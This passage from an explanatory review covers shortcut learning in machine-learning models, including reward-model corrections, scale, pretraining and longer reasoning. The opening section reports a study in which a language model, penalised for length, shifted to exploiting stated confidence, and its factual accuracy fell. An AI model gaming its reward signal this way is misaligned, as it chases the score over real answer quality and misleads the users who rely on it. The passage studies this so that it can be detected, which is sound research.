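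Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, as in the UrbanCars experiments. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, with or without a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens
- the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%
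- accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The penalty caused the changes, since training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. But confidence rose only slightly, and the shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning, so this shift may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

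They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and damage another, because the two tend to give different answers before training. Developers therefore have to examine a language model's answers after training and measure several features besides the corrected one. They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to establish that its correction had succeeded.

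### Whether scale helps

Adding parameters without changing the training data adds no exceptions to a correlation, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a shortcut. The Tülu 3 models allow a nearly direct test of this, because the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained on the same examples of how an assistant should behave. Murray and colleagues compared three accidental patterns across these sizes. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but all three models had learned the patterns to a significant degree.

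Yang, Lee and colleagues' tests include two pairs of related models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original images with misleading features | Generated images with misleading features | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
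| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |

The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on misleading images. With 124 original images, the gap on misleading images is eight questions, which could be chance. Neither pair of models suggests that larger models are less easily misled.

Newer models are not consistently better. When the cue was present, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, hallucinated less often than Qwen2-VL on COCO but more often on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues caution against comparing models directly, because their method chooses a different cue for each model.

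Broader data can help if it teaches the core feature. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learned to distinguish dogs from cats in data where the animal's colour was a shortcut. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the kind of animal. ImageNet includes many labelled dogs and cats, so pretraining had already taught the network to tell them apart.

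Letting a model reason for longer has mixed effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests models on predicting students' grades from their habits, some of which have little or no correlation with grades. With more reasoning and no worked examples, Claude Opus 4 and some other models became less accurate, and their attention could shift from hours of study to sleep and stress, but Qwen3-32B became more accurate.
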